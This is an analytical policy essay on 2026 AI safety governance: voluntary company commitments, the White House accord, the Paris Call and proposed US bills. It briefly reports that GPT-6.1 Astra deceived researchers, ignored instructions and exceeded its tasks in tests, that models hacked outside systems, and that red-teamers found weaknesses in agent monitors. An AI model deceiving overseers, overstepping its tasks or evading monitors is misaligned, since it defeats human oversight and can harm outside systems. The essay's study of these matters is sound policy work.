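In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations for securing their own software. The Future of Life Institute, a tough critic of AI companies, credits the model with finding thousands of unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI was less sure of the model's practical advantage in finding flaws, but found a real jump in its ability to exploit them, about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic could have sold this capability to anyone, but it waited until June to offer the public a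 model of the same class, with safeguards.

Anthropic had not promised to do this. Version 3.0 of its policy had dropped all references to cyber operations less than two months earlier. The written policy would have been a bad guide to what Anthropic did, which reflects well on the company's judgment but suggests that its documents are not a reliable way to predict its behaviour.

OpenAI similarly confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had been due in October and was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1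 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

Scrapping a finished flagship model is expensive, but it set OpenAI back by weeks rather than a generation. By November 17, the testing firm Artificial Analysis already ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models. OpenAI also announced the decision the day before a White House meeting about AI safety, while it was under heavy criticism for the Hugging Face incident. The decision is still welcome, but outsiders can't tell whether the same standard would block the next model unless they know what the standard is.

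OpenAI's August measures involved clearer sacrifices. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the measures to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be dangerous. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold, and accepted monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. A developer that spends a billion dollars on computing would pay about $200 million for that monitoring, far more than any fine in California's law.

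Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is the best example of a company giving up business to keep a limit it had set for itself. But the limit was narrower than it may have sounded. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that using it in the strike would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

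These cases show that leading companies will sometimes give up money for safety, but not that they will do so again, or that a company with less money and fewer critics would ever do so.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI in general. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. It has four layers:

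1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
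4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company deals with what they found.

This is a good outline. It covers training as well as release, which matters after the Hugging Face incident, and it gives the outsider someone to report to besides management. Other large companies organise their controls in roughly the same way.

News reports differ on how firmly the companies committed themselves. Some wrote that the companies "must" do these things. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports only that they "should", and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. "Should" fits the rest of the document better. But webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a closing line in which the signatories declare that "each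 of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a promise even if the earlier wording is "should".

Compliance with the accord is hard to check. The accord has no deadline, no level of danger at which a company must stop, no duty to publish the auditor's findings, and no penalty. It doesn't define "independent" or explain who picks the auditor. The words "auditor or evaluator" also let a company choose the easier option, because an outside firm that ran a few model tests would be an evaluator even if it never saw the company's internal controls. OpenAI has already presented its narrow embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

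Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each signatory's business and open to public verification. The accord does badly on all three. For example, Nvidia, which mostly sells chips, signed up to the same four layers as Anthropic.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to the accord, it may one day make sense to turn the four layers into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, which would at least make someone responsible for checking compliance.

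A legislator's adviser, for example, could check without waiting for the board by asking each of the six companies to identify its internal team, its outside assessor, the scope of the assessment, and the members of its board committee. A company that has done the work can answer in a day. If any answer were missing a year after signing, it would be fair to conclude that the company had not kept its word.

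### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France and Canada among the countries and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Paris Call includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents, which the White House accord does not. This promise is the most useful part of either document, because a flaw that lets one company's agents escape may well exist at another company. The Call is weaker on outside checks because signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company that decides testing isn't appropriate has kept its promise. Like the accord, the Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

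OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, so a checker should hold them to the stronger version of each promise. Google and Meta have promised the four layers but not the alerts.

### What can hold a company to its word

As with the 2023 White House commitments, the FTC can act against a company whose voluntary promises deceive customers. A regulator can prove a specific claim false, such as "We tested this model for biological risks before release," but not a vague one such as "We will strive to lead on safety." A company can also avoid liability by changing its policy openly, as Anthropic did in February, because doing so doesn't deceive customers.

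The FTC is now using this power on AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, in an inquiry that began that summer. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that people at other AI companies have received similar demands, and that Anthropic thinks the inquiry might lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The subpoenas don't establish that any company broke the law, but the inquiry is the first serious test of whether frontier developers' safety claims can expose them to enforcement action. Standards writers should watch which statements the FTC relies on.

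State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws, and California's attorney general can also enforce a large developer's published framework. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The law therefore made only vague promises binding and left the detailed ones voluntary. A law that enforces companies' promises also needs to set a minimum for what they promise.

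Investors have a stronger legal position than customers, since a company that misleads investors can face expensive lawsuits. Companies therefore tend to give them warnings rather than commitments. Anthropic's leaked prospectus tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning protects the company if something goes wrong but doesn't oblige it to prevent anything. Investors may also make companies less cautious. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

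Customers can stop buying from a company, but few can judge whether it did its safety tests. A large customer that buys access to a model, such as a bank or a government department, could do more by writing the promise into its contract. The contract could require the supplier to have the outside assessment described in the White House accord and hand over the report, and the customer could sue if the supplier didn't.

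Employees know the most about whether a company is keeping its promises. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with staff who have ordinary clearance, so many employees could notice a misleading cut in the public version. It also has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy, which it expanded in February 2026, when it also let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of an agreement not to criticise it.

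## Deciding whether a voluntary practice could be required of every developer

On September 13, 2026, a day after Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" for outside evaluators at OpenAI, Senator Schiff of California called for legislation requiring every AI company to have independent monitors inside it. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, described such monitors as one of the most promising suggestions around. His argument rests on the feasibility claim alone. No frontier developer had yet let such monitors in, so a bill that copied Altman's pledge would have required every company to do something that none had done. When OpenAI did let monitors in that November, it gave them much less access than Altman had promised.

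### Five tests

A practice is a good candidate for a legal requirement if it passes these tests:

1. At least one company has carried it out in full.
2. It achieved its purpose there.
3. Its cost is known, at least roughly.
4. Companies unlike the volunteers could do it.
5. It would still work if companies did it under orders.

A practice that fails one of these tests may still be worth requiring, but the drafters have to fix what made it fail. The volunteers' records are good evidence on the first two tests but poor evidence on the last two, which are predictions about other companies and other motives. Evidence on those has to come from smaller firms or from places that already require the practice.

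| Test | System cards | Tests for dangerous abilities | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out in full | Yes | Mostly | Not yet; METR's team at Anthropic is closest |
| Achieved its purpose | Partly | Partly | Too early to tell |
| Cost known | Low for the writing itself | Roughly for hacking, poorly for biology | No |
| Possible for other firms | Yes | Probably, with outside help | Unknown |
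| Survives compulsion | Probably | Only if the law covers elicitation | Could improve |

Of the voluntary practices, system cards are the best candidate for a requirement. AI21 Labs and Writer, which are much smaller than Google, disclosed more than any frontier developer on Stanford's transparency index, so a lack of money can't be the main reason some companies publish so little. California now requires a basic version of these cards, and Anthropic's have still included many embarrassing details since then. This suggests that companies can remain candid under a requirement, though the evidence comes from one company under a law with small fines.

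Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to require because a company that wants a low score can get one by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Karnofsky described such pressure at Anthropic even under the company's own rules, and a law would add to it. The law would need to set a minimum level of effort or give the tests to someone with no stake in the score. Automated tests are affordable: AISI's simulated network attack cost about $50 a run. Exercises with expert biologists have no comparable published price.

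Embedded evaluators fail the first test and can't yet be judged on the second. Their cost is also hidden, because METR takes no payment from the companies and donors fund its work. The nearest available figure is Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. Embedded evaluators may do better than the other two practices on the fifth test. Their biggest weakness today is that the company can end the arrangement or restrict what they publish, and a law could remove both powers. Employees might talk less freely to an inspector than to an invited evaluator, though they aren't very open now.

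### How leading practice becomes a legal standard

Since 1990, the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits on toxic air pollution on what the cleanest plants already achieve. In a category with at least 30 existing plants, the limit can be no looser than the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of the plants that EPA has data on. In a smaller category, EPA averages the best five. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant. EPA does not consider cost when setting these minimums, because some plants already meet them, but it must consider cost before setting a stricter limit. Existing plants generally get up to three years to comply.

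Suppose a regulator scored six AI developers out of 100 for how well each tests for dangerous abilities, then applied the same formula to them. The developers and their scores are invented.

| Developer | Invented score | Improvement needed to reach 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | None |
| B | 85 | None |
| C | 70 | None |
| D | 60 | 10 |
| E | 45 | 25 |
| F | 10 | 60 |

Six is fewer than 30, so the regulator averages the best five:

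(90 + 85 + 70 + 60 + 45) / 5 = 70

Three of the six developers would have to improve, and F would have to improve a great deal. The standard is still weaker than it sounds, because the "best five" are 83% of this industry. Averaging only the top two would put the minimum at 87.5. The formula also counts E's score, so a bad performance by E lowers the minimum and makes it easier for the developers below it to comply. If E had scored 20, the minimum would be 65.

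The small number of companies creates a second problem. If B expected the rule and reduced its testing from 85 to 60, the minimum would also fall to 65. One AI developer among six can move the average much more than one chemical plant among a hundred, so the rule gives companies a reason to volunteer less just before the regulator measures them. The regulator could avoid this by basing the minimum on what companies were doing at some date before anyone proposed the rule.

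The formula fits AI poorly in two other ways. A new entrant would have to score 90 from its first day, while D had time to reach 70. It would make more sense to hold new models from established developers to the higher standard. A testing score also has no units, unlike emissions, so changing the indicators could change the minimum, as it changed the average on Stanford's index.

American courts can also make one firm's practice a legal duty for its whole industry. In 1928 two tugs, one of them named the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the East Coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather warnings that had persuaded others to take shelter. Only one tug line supplied its fleet with radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the tugs' owner because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting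 available devices. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof.

The ruling supports requiring some practices that only one or two AI companies follow, but not all of them. Radios were cheap and reliable, and a radio would have kept those barges in harbour, so Hand's example easily passes the tests of purpose and cost, but embedded evaluators don't yet. The ruling could soon matter directly to AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI firms a duty of care. Under such a duty, a developer that skipped a cheap and proven test could not defend itself merely because its rivals skipped it too.

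European rules use the phrase "state of the art" to keep a duty current without rewriting it. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The EU's Code of Practice defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. So when one company invents a better test, its competitors' duty rises without a vote. This suits a field where tests go out of date in months. But a company can't look up the state of the art in a table, and a smaller developer may not find out that it has fallen behind until the AI Office tells it.

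### From company frameworks to statute

California's SB 53 has already turned one company practice into law, and its wording can be traced to earlier voluntary commitments. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and tied stricter safeguards to each level. OpenAI's framework, later that year, graded risks from "low" to "critical". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk. By July 2025, legislatures in California, New York and Michigan had bills that would require major developers to publish safety and security protocols explaining how they assess and reduce risk (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

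SB 53 became law that September. It requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The legislature borrowed the tiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already using them. In its findings, it acknowledged that major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The U.S. House of Representatives then took up the requirement. The July 2026 text of its *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a framework that explains the developer's approach to "identifying risk thresholds" and assessing each model against them.

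Publishing safety policies had become widespread before any state required it. By February 2025, METR's list of published policies included those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated that December, lists twelve companies with such policies and compares how they handle capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on released models, elicitation, and the conditions for halting development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through frameworks that developers publish and implement.

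This history supports the feasibility claim, within limits. Legislators required frameworks after about a dozen companies had them, including G42 in Abu Dhabi and xAI, which aren't much like Anthropic. Only two companies have had embedded evaluators. The law also copied the easier half of the practice, and the states could require the document of every developer because it commits them to little. The first frameworks set out what the company would do when a model crossed a threshold, including stopping work, while SB 53 lets each company choose both the thresholds and the response.

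### Are there enough assessors?

A law can't require outside assessment of every developer if nobody is available to do it. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six working on OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so a team of six at each would need 30 people. METR has a total staff of about 35, not all of them assessors. Covering the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take 54 people, and covering the twelve in METR's survey would take 72.

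These estimates are low because METR's and Apollo's teams concentrate on misaligned models, and a broader audit would also need experts in biology and information security. If that doubled each team, five labs would need 60 people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations could form consortia to cover the missing skills, but this wouldn't increase the number of experts.

After its recent fundraising, METR probably has more trouble finding people than money. The people it needs could also work for the companies it assesses, and a nonprofit can't match the shares those companies offer. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Strict independence rules make hiring even harder, because an auditor who can't own shares in any frontier developer gives up a lot of money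 to do the job.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue instead that the talent already exists at METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms, but that no system requires and funds independent evaluation. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification, so he has a reason to be optimistic. They are probably right about some of the work. A large audit firm could check next month whether a company followed its release procedure or controls who can copy its model weights, but even the specialists have no settled way to check whether a model is hiding its aims.

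A narrower duty would need far fewer people. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At three to six person-weeks per company, testing all twelve companies in METR's survey would take 36 to 72 person-weeks, which is less than two people working for a year. A legislator who wants an outside check on every developer soon could start with this kind of test, because it has a clear purpose and a known length and has already worked at two companies.

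The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with so few frontier labs, having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. This would solve the problem of who picks and pays the auditor, which the Gujarat experiment showed to be serious, but it wouldn't solve the shortage. The institute warns that a legal check before release would depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) having enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

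### Objections and replies

**The volunteers are the richest firms.** Most companies can't afford some of what Anthropic and Google do, but a law can exempt smaller developers. The July version of FRONTIER sets two size classes, based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Both would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. Only the very large developers would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, defended these tiers in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced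 AI* (2026) as a way to spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

Companies of that size can afford an audit. The smallest "large" developer spends about $333 million a year on AI. An AAL-1 audit at the top of the estimated range would cost $600,000, or 0.18% of that spending. For the smallest "very large" developer, a $1 million audit would cost 0.03% of annual AI spending. Finding staff time and outside expertise is harder than paying the fee.

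The bigger problem with size thresholds is that they measure the company, although the danger comes from the model. A developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply could fall below the spending limit and escape almost all the requirements. The July text makes this worse over time because it lets the responsible official raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them, even as better methods make capable models cheaper to train. An earlier federal draft had a similar gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws in the comparison apply their basic duties at any revenue.

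In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would instead cover any model that passes certain scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. His proposal exempts everything below the frontier, including work by start-ups and universities. It has the advantage of covering cheap but capable models, but it also rewards developers whose models do badly on the benchmarks, so the tests would need safeguards against deliberate underperformance. A sensible law could use both measures and cover any developer that meets either.

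**Rules may freeze immature tests.** A statute that named ExploitBench would have been out of date the day GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Freedman also objects to writing perfect rules "and freezing them in place" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. The usual solution is to set the duty in the statute and let someone who can change the test choose it. FRONTIER's July text would have the Commerce Department review its requirements for frameworks at least once a year. Outside assessors would propose their own methods and lose their licences if technology made those methods obsolete. Hassabis wants updates "perhaps quarterly to start", and wants the standards body to retire benchmarks that models have mastered.

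This reply works for tests that measure ability, where a newer and harder version usually exists. It is less convincing for alignment, because updating a method every quarter doesn't help if no version of it works. A law on alignment testing can reasonably require a company to give qualified outsiders access and publish what they find, but it can't yet reasonably require a pass mark.

**Smaller and open-weight developers may be shut out.** An open-weight developer publishes the model itself, so anyone can run it, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. Such a company can test a model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but duties after release are harder to meet. Hassabis wants developers to help fix critical vulnerabilities found after release, yet an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. A law that required companies to monitor every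 user, or to withdraw a dangerous model, would in effect ban open weights.

Legislators may decide that a ban is right for the most dangerous models, since nobody can recall them once they are released. They should make that decision openly, not by accident in a clause about monitoring. Hassabis would apply the same checks to open and closed models from any country and give open-source developers seats on the board, which is fairer and safer than an exemption. Smaller companies could also get longer deadlines. FRONTIER's July text gives a developer 90 days after first qualifying as large to publish its framework, and no developer has to publish one until a year after enactment.

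**Companies may be less candid once disclosure carries penalties.** Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents of 2026 "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". They offer this as an argument for independent verification, and it is a good one, but it also shows that a careless law could discourage such disclosures. If companies are fined for incidents they report and usually face no penalty for those they keep quiet, they will report fewer, and their lawyers will edit the reports they still make.

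American aviation regulators found a partial answer in the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and promptly reports it to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The regulator gives up some punishments and gets a great deal of information about near misses. AI laws could also encourage disclosure by punishing concealment much more heavily than the fault, and by letting companies report sensitive details in private, as California already does. FRONTIER's July text applies the idea to assessors. An assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to be acceptably safe, but not if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives assessors a strong reason to record the problems they find.

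Independent access matters more than any of these incentives, because an assessor who can read a company's records doesn't have to rely on the company to disclose its own problems. A mandate would therefore undermine embedded evaluators less than it would undermine system cards, which companies write entirely themselves.

### The routes proposed in 2026

AI company leaders disagree about how much should be compulsory at the start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from the day it opened. Demis Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Frontier developers would at first share models for assessment voluntarily, up to 30 days before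 release. Once the assessments had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

Starting with a voluntary phase is a sensible response to the five tests. It would show whether the assessments work, what they cost, and whether companies other than Google can pass them, before the law required anyone to. The move to the second phase is the weak point, because Hassabis sets no date for it and doesn't explain who would decide that the assessments are good enough. A board funded by the industry might never decide that they are. FINRA is also a stronger body than the comparison suggests, because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, whereas an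 AI developer could stay out, at least during the first phase.

Three stronger proposals are before Congress, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and a power to block dangerous models.

| | Hassabis's standards body | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
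|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | None in Congress | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who assesses | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before release | Voluntary review, later a required pass | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government safety standards, and a power to block |
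| Internal use | Not the focus | Developers explain how they decide on it (July text) | Main control is at release | Tests before internal use too |
| Main doubt | Whether the voluntary phase ever ends | Whether assessors can be strict without a common standard | Whether approvals can keep pace with releases | An 18-month wait for most measures |

The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's November revision sets a federal minimum and leaves stronger state laws in place. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. In exchange, she lost the formal backing of Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her.

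Of the three bills, FRONTIER is closest to what companies have already done. It builds on published frameworks, which a dozen companies have, and on outside review, which several have tried. But under the July text, assessors would also have had to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a question no voluntary reviewer has answered. Two honest assessors could disagree about that by a factor of a hundred. Without binding federal standards to narrow the question, a developer would have a strong incentive to look for the assessor most likely to give a favorable answer.

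MONITOR would require approval before each advanced model goes on sale. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the Trump administration already does, and it would at least replace a secret process with a statute. It would rely on licensed private assessors rather than government testers, and if there were too few, models would be delayed or assessors would rush. It also focuses on release, but the model mostly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was never going to be released.

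SAFE AI would deal with that gap by having models tested before a company uses them internally. Its sponsors announced the plan on November 19 in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the discussion draft followed about two weeks later. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It would also let CAISI make companies set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. No company has demonstrated such a limit in practice, so the case for this part has to rest on the size of the danger rather than the feasibility claim, and its supporters would do better to argue for it on that basis.

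The case for requiring the draft's embedded evaluators is less clear. METR's team at Anthropic shows that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer without stealing its secrets or halting its research. But SAFE AI would send government staff, backed by state power, to companies that didn't invite them. The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's arrangement but would fit this one. Such a requirement would also be new, and the first few months at Anthropic are weak evidence of how it would work at xAI. Most of the measures wouldn't start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. CAISI could use some of that time to hire staff and test the arrangement at one willing company and one reluctant one.

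States may act first. In November, California unveiled proposals for independent monitors inside AI labs and for emergency shutdowns, as Hashim and colleagues reported. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. A rush to hire from such a small field could easily produce some poor audits, so a legislator's adviser should examine closely who is hired and what they are allowed to see. The rush should also produce evidence about companies that would not otherwise have hired an auditor, which is what the feasibility claim most lacks.

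## Testing whether voluntary practice delays or replaces regulation

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House accord, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia on access to AI models before release. A good economic theory explains how companies' promises to police themselves could lead Congress not to regulate, as the substitution claim holds. Other industries provide evidence for and against the theory. The events of September 29 fit it less well than they seem to.

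### Doing just enough to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models voluntary action as a way for companies to deter the public from lobbying for a law. Companies first decide how much to do voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Companies therefore want to do just enough at the start that a campaign for a law isn't worth its cost.

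Suppose, as a simplified example, that a safety law would be worth $100 million to the public and cost companies $50 million. A campaign for the law would cost the public $40 million and would succeed. If companies do nothing, the public should campaign, because it would gain 100 − 40 = $60 million.

Now suppose companies voluntarily do safety work worth *v* million dollars to the public. The law would add only the remaining 100 − *v*, so the public campaigns only if:

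100 − *v* > 40

Once *v* reaches 60, the campaign is no longer worth running. If every dollar companies spend on safety is worth two dollars to the public, they can raise *v* to 60 by spending $30 million, $20 million less than the law would have cost them.

| $ million | Law after a campaign | Just enough voluntary work | A generous margin | Work that only looks like enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
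| Benefit to the public | 100 | 60 | 70 | 25 |
| Cost of the campaign | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public's net gain | 60 | 60 | 70 | 25 |
| Cost to companies | 50 | 30 | 35 | 12.5 |

If companies do just enough voluntary work to prevent a law, the public does as well as it would have under that law, and the companies save money. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which everyone gains, because nobody has to pay for a political fight. The public can even do better than it would have under the law. Companies don't know exactly how much a campaign for the law would cost, so they might do more voluntary work than they need to, to be safe.

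The last column should worry a legislator, because the public believes it is getting 60 and doesn't campaign, but it gets only 25. This could easily happen with AI, because outsiders can't check most of what the companies promise. The public also loses if the voluntary work doesn't last. Anthropic removed its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy, whereas a law stays in force until someone repeals it. Some of the people at risk also have no say in whether to campaign, since a pandemic started with a model's help would kill people in many countries whose citizens can't lobby Congress.

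The model also predicts that companies do more when a law is easier to win. If the campaign cost $10 million, they would have to provide $90 million. If it cost more than $100 million, they could do nothing. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew. The researchers used the membership of conservation groups to measure that threat.

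Experiments suggest that people respond to voluntary programmes much as the model assumes. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the American Political Science Review, tested voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The accord nearly meets that condition, since most of the leading American developers signed it. But the experiments measured what people wanted from government, and legislators may not act on those wishes.

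In at least one case, a regulator held off on regulating. The EPA did so with coal ash, the toxic residue of burning coal, after American power companies opposed rules and adopted a voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, the best-studied voluntary scheme, in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The association made the scheme a condition of membership. Members accepted six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress, much as AI developers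 choose their own danger thresholds. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the scheme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that manufacturers must report. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same industry.

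Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the scheme began, and afterwards they improved no faster, or more slowly in some versions of the analysis. The whole industry's weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, so the trade association could have cited a real improvement that its scheme had apparently not caused. After 1990, companies outside the scheme began improving faster, while members continued to improve at roughly the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention towards non-members.

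Companies chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. A company with plants that are hard to clean up might join to get advice, and its slow progress would then make the scheme look bad. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking at the other plants a company owned. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey persuades its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the others.

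They found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, and that in several versions of the analysis it raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%. Their final estimate, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, enough to cancel nearly four years of the usual decline.

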